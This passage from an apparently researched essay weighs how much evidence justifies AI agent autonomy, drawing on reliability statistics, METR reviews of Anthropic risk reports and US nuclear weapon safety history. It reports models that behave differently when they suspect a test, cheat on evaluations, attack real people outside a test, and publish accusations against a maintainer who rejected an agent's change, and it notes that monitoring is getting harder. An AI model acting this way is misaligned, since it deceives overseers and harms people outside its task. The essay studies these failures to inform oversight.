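Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million actions, the utility needs about 3 million actions without a failure. For the three jobs in the earlier example, where the condition *p* ≤ *T*/*L* determined the acceptable error rate, the rule gives these results:

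| Job | Highest acceptable *p* | Clean actions needed | Time at 10,000 actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting maintenance schedules | 1 in 50 | 150 | Less than a week |
| Changing the dose within a narrow band | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 7 months |
| Changing the dose without limit | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 years |

A single failure raises the required number of actions from 3 million to about 4.7 million. An agent that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of one in a million, has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3 million actions without a failure. It would need a failure rate ten times lower to have about a three-in-four chance.

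Software has one advantage over surgeons, because many copies can build a shared record. If 300 utilities ran the same model, they could collect 3 million actions in a year. Pooling helps much less with nuclear accidents. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and confirming the American benchmark would take 3 million reactor-years without a large release. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima amount to about one such release in 10,000 reactor-years. Few of those reactors had to meet the American benchmark, so that rate doesn't refute the American calculations, but no operating record could have confirmed them. The engineers responsible for the safety of US nuclear weapons likewise refused to treat the lack of an accidental nuclear explosion as proof that the weapons were safe.

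### Why an agent's actions are not independent trials

The rule of three works only if the actions are independent and resemble the ones still to come. The dosing agent's 288 changes a day mostly respond to the same river, weather and sensors. In the worst case, one faulty sensor makes every change that day wrong, and the utility should then count days rather than changes. Three million changes take about 10,400 days, so a clean record would show only that fewer than one day in about 3,500 is bad, which is 288 times weaker than the one in a million the utility wanted.

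A record from quiet years also contains almost no evidence about how a system would handle a flood that muddies the river once in two decades. In November 1979, a training tape somehow got into a working US nuclear warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI system that relied on that data would almost certainly have reported one. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to recognise the mistake. Such a system could have failed that day even after decades of reading the sensors correctly.

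Attackers search for an input that makes the agent fail and then reuse it, so a failure that happens once in a million ordinary actions can happen every time they try. Each model update also restarts the count, so if the supplier released a new version every few months, even 300 utilities working together would never finish the test.

The 300 utilities would also share the model's faults. An error in a chemical supplier's data sheet might cause the same overdose at all of them, whereas 300 human operators would be less likely to make the same mistake on the same day. Using a second model to check the first may help less than it seems. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of a program that students, working separately, had written to the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they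 would have by chance.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic assesses its most capable models much more by judgment than by counting trials. In August 2026 it gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment.

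METR reviewed the new rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

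METR had relied on similar reasoning before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as an important reason for accepting that the risk was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It still accepted that the risk was low because other evidence indicated that the model was not capable enough to automate research.

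A model's inability to do serious harm doesn't show that it can be trusted or that a stronger successor will behave well, so a safety argument based on weakness gets worse as models improve. METR is also finding it harder to tell how strong the models are. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the results did not allow it to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

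By November METR was less sure how capable Anthropic's models were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A capability threshold can trigger safeguards in time only if the company can tell when a model has reached it.

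### Models that suspect a test

If a company can't argue that its model is too weak to do harm, it has to show that the model behaves well. Many models now recognise when they may be being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In March 2026, evaluation awareness was METR's main point of disagreement with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

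The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since found the problem in a newer model. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96 per cent of trials, only 120,000 of 3 million clean trials would provide evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time. The upper bound on its failure rate would then rise from one in a million to one in 40,000.

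The real effect could be far smaller, since a model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32 and 36 per cent. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

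The direction matters because suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model attacked people outside the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the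 test.

Good test results can therefore be difficult to interpret. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI did not rule out that they would, because the models might have recognised the evaluation and it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. In a separate analysis of a set of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model had tried to cheat at least some of the time, so a pass might not demonstrate the skill that the test was meant to measure.

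Another weakness of staged trust is that a record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If staff detect a fraction *c* of failures, the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*cn*), so a utility that notices half of its agent's errors needs twice as many clean actions for the same bound. Detection may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

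### Evidence other than trials

Supporters of the competence rule can reply that engineers certify a bridge by calculating the load it can bear, not by driving 3 million lorries over it. Similar evidence is available for some software.

In formal verification, engineers define a property that a program must have and prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved such properties for small neural networks that help drones avoid collisions. Each network had about 300 artificial neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. It is hard even to say what to prove about a language model, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a sensible response to every situation at a water plant. But the utility can define a maximum dose and prove that a short program between the model and the pump never passes on a larger one.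 The proof covers even floods and malicious instructions to the model, provided that the maximum is right and nobody tampers with the program or the pump.

Simulation can supply rare conditions on demand. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions happens during a flood. If it gets through 30,000 simulated flood actions without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate in floods below 1 in 10,000, so floods add less than 1 in 10 million to its overall failure rate. The utility would need about 30 million real actions to see 30,000 during floods. Aviation regulators have accepted tests in place of airline experience. The Boeing 777 received permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport when it entered service in 1995, after a long programme of ground and flight tests. But a simulation leaves out conditions that nobody has thought of, and a language model might recognise it as a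 simulation.

The utility would gain most by restricting the agent to a narrow band of doses, which cuts the evidence it needs from 3 million clean actions to 6,000. Zheng and colleagues similarly accept that a less capable system may have more freedom than a better one if its scope is tight enough. The figure of 6,000 applies only while the band is enforced. If the agent could widen the band by changing a setting or persuading an engineer, the average loss from an error could return to $1 million, and seven months of good doses would fall far short of the evidence the utility needs. The utility would therefore have to test the device that enforces the band as carefully as it tests the model, as a supporter of the hazard rule would also ask.

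## The case for capping autonomy everywhere

Under either the hazard rule or the competence rule, the utility could let Model B draft maintenance schedules for months without anyone checking on it. People who favour a general cap would refuse, because they think independence from people is itself dangerous. An unwatched agent can misread its job or pick up a malicious instruction with nobody there to stop it, and in their view it hardly matters whether the agent was first assigned to run a pump or manage a calendar.

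Most supporters of a cap would still allow a good deal of autonomy below it. They disagree about what counts as too much.

### Agents that write their own code

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued for a cap in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They grade systems by how much of a program's course the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
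|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and what it does next |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs |

They then examine how raising the level affects values such as efficiency, privacy and safety. The effect on efficiency is mixed, depending on whether the agent is accurate enough to save time rather than waste it. They conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. They single out the top level because of risks like those to security. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent can write its own code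 and open a breach that its developers did not foresee.

These conclusions come from reasoning about each value, not from measuring agents. The scale also fits the argument poorly, because it measures something closer to reach than to independence from people. A coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts is at the top level even if an engineer approves every script, and such agents are now ordinary tools. An agent restricted to a fixed set of functions stays below the top level, even if it runs unwatched for a year and one of the functions sets the chlorine dose.

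### The false alarm of June 1980

Mitchell and colleagues take their historical evidence from nuclear warning systems. According to Kimball (2019), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980 to tell him that warning computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Officers checked the warning against other systems, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert. Three days later, a false display of about 2,000 missiles sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft.

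Mitchell and colleagues credit human cross-checking with revealing the error, but the error was easy to catch. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes displays that showed two missiles, then none, then 200, with different numbers at different command posts. A simple program could have rejected an attack that kept changing size and that no other system confirmed. The incident is good evidence for independent checks but weaker evidence that a person has to make them. The 1979 training tape better supports the case for human checks because it showed a realistic attack.

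Nuclear warning is about as dangerous as work gets, so the hazard rule would require human control there too. The false alarms are therefore not evidence that someone needs to watch an agent doing harmless work.

### A limit on unsupervised steps

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting the number of actions an agent takes before a person steps in. Regulators have often treated the computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that agents now gain much of their planning ability from computation they do while working. That computation is harder to count than the agents' actions, since agents can store results and reuse each other's.

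Osogami is worried about human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. Developers can remove any action that is dangerous by itself, but they can't be certain what thousands or millions of carefully chosen actions will add up to. Osogami therefore proposes letting agents take *T* actions in a row only after enough evidence has accumulated that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. A developer would send a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the maximum number it may take between human interventions, and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit. If several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions, although Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

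The step from *T* − 1 to *T* depends on an assumption. Let *g*(*z*) be the unknown danger of a sequence *z*, on a scale where the sequence is acceptable if *g*(*z*) ≤ 0. Osogami assumes that the danger of two sequences never differs by more than the distance *d* between them:

|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z′*).

If a sequence has a danger of −1 or less, every sequence within a distance of 1 of it must then be acceptable. In the simplest version, the distance is the difference in length, so adding one action to such a sequence always leaves it acceptable.

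However, two sequences of the same length are then at distance zero, so the assumption makes a hundred web searches as dangerous as a hundred commands to a pump. Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and would give different kinds of agents different limits. Evidence would also be hard to gather. An agent with 10 possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, so developers could test only a tiny sample and would run into the same statistical limits as supporters of the competence rule.

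Osogami would also prohibit any agent with access to a single action that could cause a catastrophe, such as launching a nuclear weapon. This is a hazard test, and the limit on length applies only to agents that pass it.

### Permanent and temporary caps

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, set the cap at a higher level of autonomy. On their scale, a system first pursues the objectives people set, then adapts to changes in its surroundings, and finally develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it reaches the last stage without responsible human oversight. They think the cap should be permanent because some of the arguments for it will always hold.

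But Adewumi and colleagues set a lower cap for weapons because of what weapons can destroy. They say an autonomous weapon that merely adapts to its surroundings is enough to threaten humanity if nobody oversees it.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) opposes deploying fully autonomous language-model agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development". If better agents could later be exempted, its position is a cautious form of the competence rule.

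### Five roles for the user

A cap is practical only if developers can make an agent less independent than its abilities would allow. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that they can. The essay defines five levels by the role left to the user. At the water utility, they might look like this:

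| Level | User's role | What happens at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A member of staff plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as a chart of yesterday's readings |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks between them, and the person can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the person for advice and preferences |
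| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or is about to take an action that needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The person can read the logs and press an emergency stop |

The essay describes one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and environment at each. It also separates autonomy from "agency", which depends on an agent's tools, much as IMDA separates autonomy from action-space. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

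The calculator agent is a problem for anyone who wants the same cap everywhere, because it is hard to say whom it endangers. Feng and colleagues recommend something close to the hazard rule rather than a uniform cap, with level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow exceptions where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world or where a person's involvement would make the result worse.

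They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a new tool would mean renewing the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would start with no human help and add more until the agent passed. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to its competence than to the design choice the certificate is supposed to record.

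### A sealed simulation and a chemical plant

Suppose the utility builds a simulation of its plant on a computer with no network connection. An agent runs there for a month, writing its own code and dosing simulated water, and nobody checks on it until the end. The agent is at the top of Mitchell's scale and at level 5 of the Knight Institute's. A cap on full autonomy, read literally, forbids this. The hazard rule allows it because the agent can't affect the real water supply.

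Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, would make only a narrow exception for cases like this. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. A supporter of the cap can add that seals can fail, as they did when Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside its test. But that objection is about what the agent could reach, and the hazard rule would also forbid the experiment if the seal were doubtful.

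An agent in a live chemical plant might propose each valve movement for an operator to approve. A general cap would allow this because the agent never acts alone. Under the hazard rule, the owner still has to ask what one mistaken approval could release and whether the operator can recognise a bad proposal. If Model B proposed doses without limit at the water utility and an operator caught half of its errors, the arrangement would satisfy the cap, but the town would face a risk 50 times higher than the utility accepts.

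The hazard rule handles both cases better, which suggests that danger and independence have to be assessed separately, though they are hard to separate neatly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's potential impact from 0 to 5 by combining its control over an environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reached only through people. Total control of a simulation scores 3, the same as limited control of physical equipment, although they present the scores as a first approximation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, but its example of a 10 for impact is direct access to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so a lack of supervision raises both scores.

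### Harmless tools and nobody watching

The case for a general cap is much stronger when an agent runs for weeks with tools that nobody would think to restrict. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. After a volunteer maintainer rejected a coding agent's change to a software project because AI had written it, the agent searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the stranger's place. A third ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into cutting its prices to zero and buying a live fish, and the business went broke.

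A reviewer assessing these agents beforehand would have seen web searches, gym bookings and snacks. The harm grew out of what the agents did between one human check and the next. Suppose an agent starts to go wrong at a random moment and then costs *c* dollars an hour until somebody notices at the next check. If checks are *h* hours apart, the fault lasts *h*/2 hours on average, so

average loss = *c* × *h*/2.

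A fault that loses $10 an hour costs $120 on average if someone checks every day, and $3,600 if someone checks every 30 days. The tools are the same in both cases, so the loss is 30 times larger only because of less frequent checks.

Supporters of the hazard rule could reply that an owner can limit many such losses in advance. The vending agent could lose only the money and stock it controlled. The damage from a published accusation is harder to limit. Supporters could rightly say that the ability to publish was never harmless, but then almost every agent with internet access would count as dangerous, and the hazard rule would become almost a general cap.

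The cap has a drawback here too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that nobody can review every action of an agent meant to run unattended. Requiring such reviews would end overnight work. Fortune (2026) quotes a defence of always-on agents for simple, low-stakes jobs where mistakes are tolerable, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and reporting anything interesting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on the action's risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. A limit like Osogami's is a workable compromise for agents whose hazards are uncertain, because it requires a person to check on them from time to time but not to approve each step.

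### Evidence that would separate the two views

The largest relevant set of cases comes from Wang and colleagues, but it can't settle the question. They examined 695 reported incidents from 2016 to 2026 and classed 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high, depending on whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. They sorted the failures into 12 types, all of which occurred at both levels. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy.

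That last figure fits the argument for a cap. But nobody knows how many agents ran at each level without incident, so the counts can't be used to work out incident rates, as Wang and colleagues make clear. High-autonomy cases also come mostly from later years, when agents were more capable. The incident databases don't record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could reverse the result.

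Some of the worst outcomes involved hardly any autonomy. One of Meta's chatbots told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died trying to get there. A cap on autonomy would not have prevented this, and neither would a hazard review limited to the chatbot's tools, because the harm came from the man acting on what the chatbot told him.

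An experiment could compare the two views better. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the model and the task fixed while changing how people are involved. Researchers would also have to vary how dangerous the tools are, which gives four groups. Both sides expect little harm from closely watched agents with safe tools and a lot from unwatched agents with dangerous ones, so the two mixed groups would be more informative. If unwatched agents with safe tools caused serious harm about as often as watched agents with dangerous tools, that would strongly support a general cap. If unwatched agents with safe tools rarely caused serious harm, the cap would mostly prevent useful work.

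Reviewers would have to rate the tools before the trials began. Otherwise, if a safe-looking tool caused harm, a supporter of the hazard rule could say it had been dangerous all along.

The experiment would also need to be large. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 run in 1,000 when people check often and in 2 in 1,000 when they don't. Researchers would need about 23,500 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could hardly do the dangerous half of those runs in real plants, and in a simulation some models would infer that they were probably being tested.

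## How nuclear weapons were made safe against accidents

A device that limits the dose from a chlorine pump is of little use if it works only in the failures its designers foresaw. Critics of the hazard rule can fairly ask whether engineers can do better, since they usually show that something is safe by listing the ways it could fail and dealing with each one. American nuclear weapons designers worked this way until the late 1960s, when they concluded that they could never list every possible failure. They then set out to build weapons that would stay safe even in accidents nobody had foreseen.

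Most public accounts of this work come from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the systems that arm and fire the weapons. Sandia's engineers are therefore describing their own achievement, though they are often blunt about earlier mistakes.

### Removable cores

In a typical nuclear weapon, conventional explosive crushes a core of plutonium or uranium to start the nuclear explosion. Early American bombs had a removable core, which travelled in its own container until the crew inserted it, usually during the flight. If the aircraft crashed before then, the conventional explosive might go off, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. Safety therefore did not depend on predicting how hot a fire would get or which wires would touch. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this arrangement "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because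 the weapon did not exist until somebody put it together.

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) lists the disadvantages of keeping the core separate from the weapon. The services had to keep track of the cores, workers received more radiation, and nobody could insert a core into a missile's warhead in flight. Assembly also took time that the United States might not have after a surprise attack. In the late 1950s the laboratories changed to sealed weapons, in which the core was always inside the explosive. A sealed weapon needed only electrical energy to detonate, so its safety depended on switches that kept that energy away from the detonators.

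In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion as a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". But a 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because a weapon that was ready for use could never be completely safe.

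### Goldsboro, January 1961

Soon after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak in its right wing broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of the eight people aboard. The plane was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each more than 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. H. D. Bickelman, who went to the site for Sandia, reported that the survivors said all the switches were in their safe positions when they bailed out (*Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, 1961).

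Before either bomb could explode, several things had to happen in order. First, somebody had to pull out its safing pins, which were on a lanyard that ran to the cockpit so that the crew could pull them before an attack. As the B-52 twisted apart, it pulled the lanyard. The first bomb then fell out of the aircraft, which started a generator inside the bomb, as it would have over a target.

Once the bomb fell with its generator armed, the later steps followed as "a natural consequence," according to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). Air-pressure switches operated during the descent, the parachute opened, a timer ran to the end, and the low-voltage and high-voltage batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

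The arm/safe switch stopped the signal because it was still in the safe position. The crew would have armed it by sending it 28 volts from the cockpit. Investigators found the bomb standing upright with its nose about 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the bomb hit the ground before its timer had finished, and its high-voltage battery never came on. When investigators dug up the arm/safe switch, it showed ARM because the impact had turned the indicator. The impact had also broken the switch internally, and Bickelman concluded that its contacts had never closed.

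Bickelman reported that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. In a sense, most of them had. The pressure switches and the timer were there to establish that the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, and the bomb had in fact fallen. A pressure switch cannot distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one.

One accident could therefore defeat several safeguards at once. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* counts four safeguards on the first bomb. The breakup and fall disabled or activated three of them. If an engineer had given each safeguard a 1 in 100 chance of failing and multiplied the four together, the estimated chance of all four failing would have been 1 in 100 million. But if a fall was almost certain to disable or activate three of them, the real probability in this kind of accident would have been about 1 in 100.

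The fourth safeguard was not especially reliable either. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film in which an engineer says that this type of switch had been operated inadvertently in 30-some incidents. A short circuit could deliver the 28 volts, and so could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Anyone judging the bomb by its record would still have counted Goldsboro as another accident without a nuclear explosion.

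### One in a million per accident

Early attempts to set a safety standard for nuclear weapons were rather arbitrary. Weaver describes a Defense Department study which assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs.

By 1967 a typical military requirement limited the probability of an accidental explosion to one in a million, but did not specify whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains why this worried Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on the Pentagon's behalf. If the limit was per weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance that one of them would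 explode was

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01,

or 1 in 100, which no politician could defend. In March 1968 Walske issued two separate limits:

| Conditions | Examples | Maximum probability of an accidental nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in which the weapon must remain reliable | Storage, transport, routine handling | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal, in which it may stop working but must stay safe | Crashes, fires, lightning | 1 in a million for each weapon in each accident |

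For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the total risk comes to 1 in 100,000. Both limits cover malfunctions before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. A separate requirement was that if the conventional explosive went off from a single point, as it might in a crash or fire, the chance of a nuclear explosion had to be below 1 in a million.

The limit for accidents applies to the probability of an explosion once an accident has happened. Some agencies had previously multiplied this probability by the probability of an accident, which made a dangerous weapon look safer if its aircraft seldom crashed. Under Walske's wording, the Air Force could not bring a weapon within the limit by reducing the number of crashes.

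The accident record could not show whether any weapon met these limits. Between 1950 and 1980 the United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents and no accidental nuclear explosion. Even if these had been independent trials of one design, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 9 per cent, far above one in a million. In fact they involved many designs, and some of the weapons did not have their cores inside.

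The accidents also differed from one another. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which, according to Wolfgang, their designers had not anticipated.

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, points out that realistic accident tests destroy expensive hardware and that some require facilities nobody has. Even if all these tests were possible, Donnell argues, no number of them would be enough to show that a weapon is safe, because nobody knows what the next accident will be like.

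### The burned circuit boards

Engineers had tried to make up for the shortage of evidence with calculations. They built fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster through all the combinations of failures that could cause it, and gave each failure a probability. To do that, they had to make assumptions about how each part would behave, such as that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon unable to fire.

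Stevens became head of a new nuclear safety department at Sandia in 1968, and its engineers began to check such assumptions by experiment. Circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. A short circuit to ground could cause further damage instead of disabling the weapon. A fire could also fairly easily put 28 volts across a safety switch, the voltage that the arm/safe switch at Goldsboro needed.

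The department displayed the damaged parts in what it called the burned board room, for Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials, some of whom reacted angrily (National Security Archive, 2022). The boards were convincing evidence that some inputs to the fault trees were wrong, however sophisticated the trees had become. Plummer and Greenwood call this a "fatal flaw". Engineers had been "expecting the accident to manufacture" a safety device out of charred insulation or melted solder. The event trees that Saltini and Pan propose for nuclear command systems could have the same flaw.

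In 1961 the weapons laboratories had already recommended isolating energy sources from the detonators and designing parts so that a failure would leave the weapon safe. After the burned boards, Sandia's engineers stopped relying on ordinary parts to fail safely and designed a few special parts that would. They called this approach Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

### Isolation

Donnell defines the aim as a weapon that is safe in any accident, including accidents its designers did not consider. To achieve this, the designers keep out, until the weapon can no longer work, any energy that could set it off.

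Engineers begin by enclosing the parts essential to a nuclear explosion, such as the detonators, in a barrier against outside energy. The space inside is called the exclusion region. As long as the barrier holds, the wiring outside can melt, short-circuit or send false signals without causing a nuclear explosion. Engineers therefore don't need to know what thousands of ordinary parts would do in a fire.

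A perfect barrier would make the weapon completely safe but also useless, because a legitimate order could not set it off. The designers have to let the intended energy through while blocking energy from an accident.

### Incompatibility, the strong link and the unique signal

Energy enters through a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that forms part of the barrier. The switch blocks energy until it receives a signal unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. The old arm/safe switch fell far short of this requirement because its 28-volt signal came from the aircraft's ordinary power supply. Wolfgang similarly says designers should avoid using 440-volt, three-phase power as a signal because it is a common commercial supply.

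A strong link instead requires a particular pattern of pulses, the unique signal. There are two kinds of pulse, and the pattern often has 24 of them. The number of possible patterns is

2²⁴ = 16,777,216,

so a random sequence would have a chance of about 1 in 17 million of being right. Accidents are not that random. A loose wire that keeps touching the same terminal could easily produce 24 identical pulses, although that is only one of the 17 million patterns. Designers therefore analyse each pattern to make sure that natural sources are very unlikely to generate it.

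Most strong links also lock after a single wrong pulse, and later pulses have no effect. Without this lock, a damaged circuit that sent 100 random pulses a second would produce about 360,000 overlapping sequences of 24 pulses in an hour, with about a 2 per cent chance that one of them would be correct.

The unique signal comes from outside the weapon when the crew deliberately arms it. The weapon does not store the signal, so a damaged circuit inside it has no copy to send. With this design, the fall at Goldsboro would still have operated the pressure switches and the timer, but it would not have produced the signal.

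The pattern does not need to be secret, because secrecy adds no protection against an accident such as a fire. Stevens describes the pulses for an early switch of this kind as "a code but not in a cryptographic sense". A thief who knew the pattern and had the equipment to send it could operate the strong link. The coded locks, which were separate devices, were meant to keep thieves out.

Even a good strong link protects a weapon only if people don't bypass it. The first weapon with the new safety devices was a version of the B61 bomb. The Air Force kept some of these bombs on alert in Europe under ageing F-4 fighters that could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens suggested that the loading crew send the signal on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood on alert without one of their two main safeguards.

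### Inoperability and the weak link

A hot enough fire could melt the strong link while the rest of the weapon still works, and stray electricity could then reach the detonators. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails permanently before the strong link does. It is often a capacitor that stores the energy to fire the detonators and contains a material with a low melting point.

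Suppose the capacitor fails at 200°C and the strong link holds until 600°C. If both heat up together, the capacitor will always fail first, whatever fuels the fire and however long it burns. Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race, and Wolfgang compares it to asking whether a steel padlock or an ice cream bar will melt first. The engineers need to know how the two materials respond to heat, but not what kind of accident will heat them.

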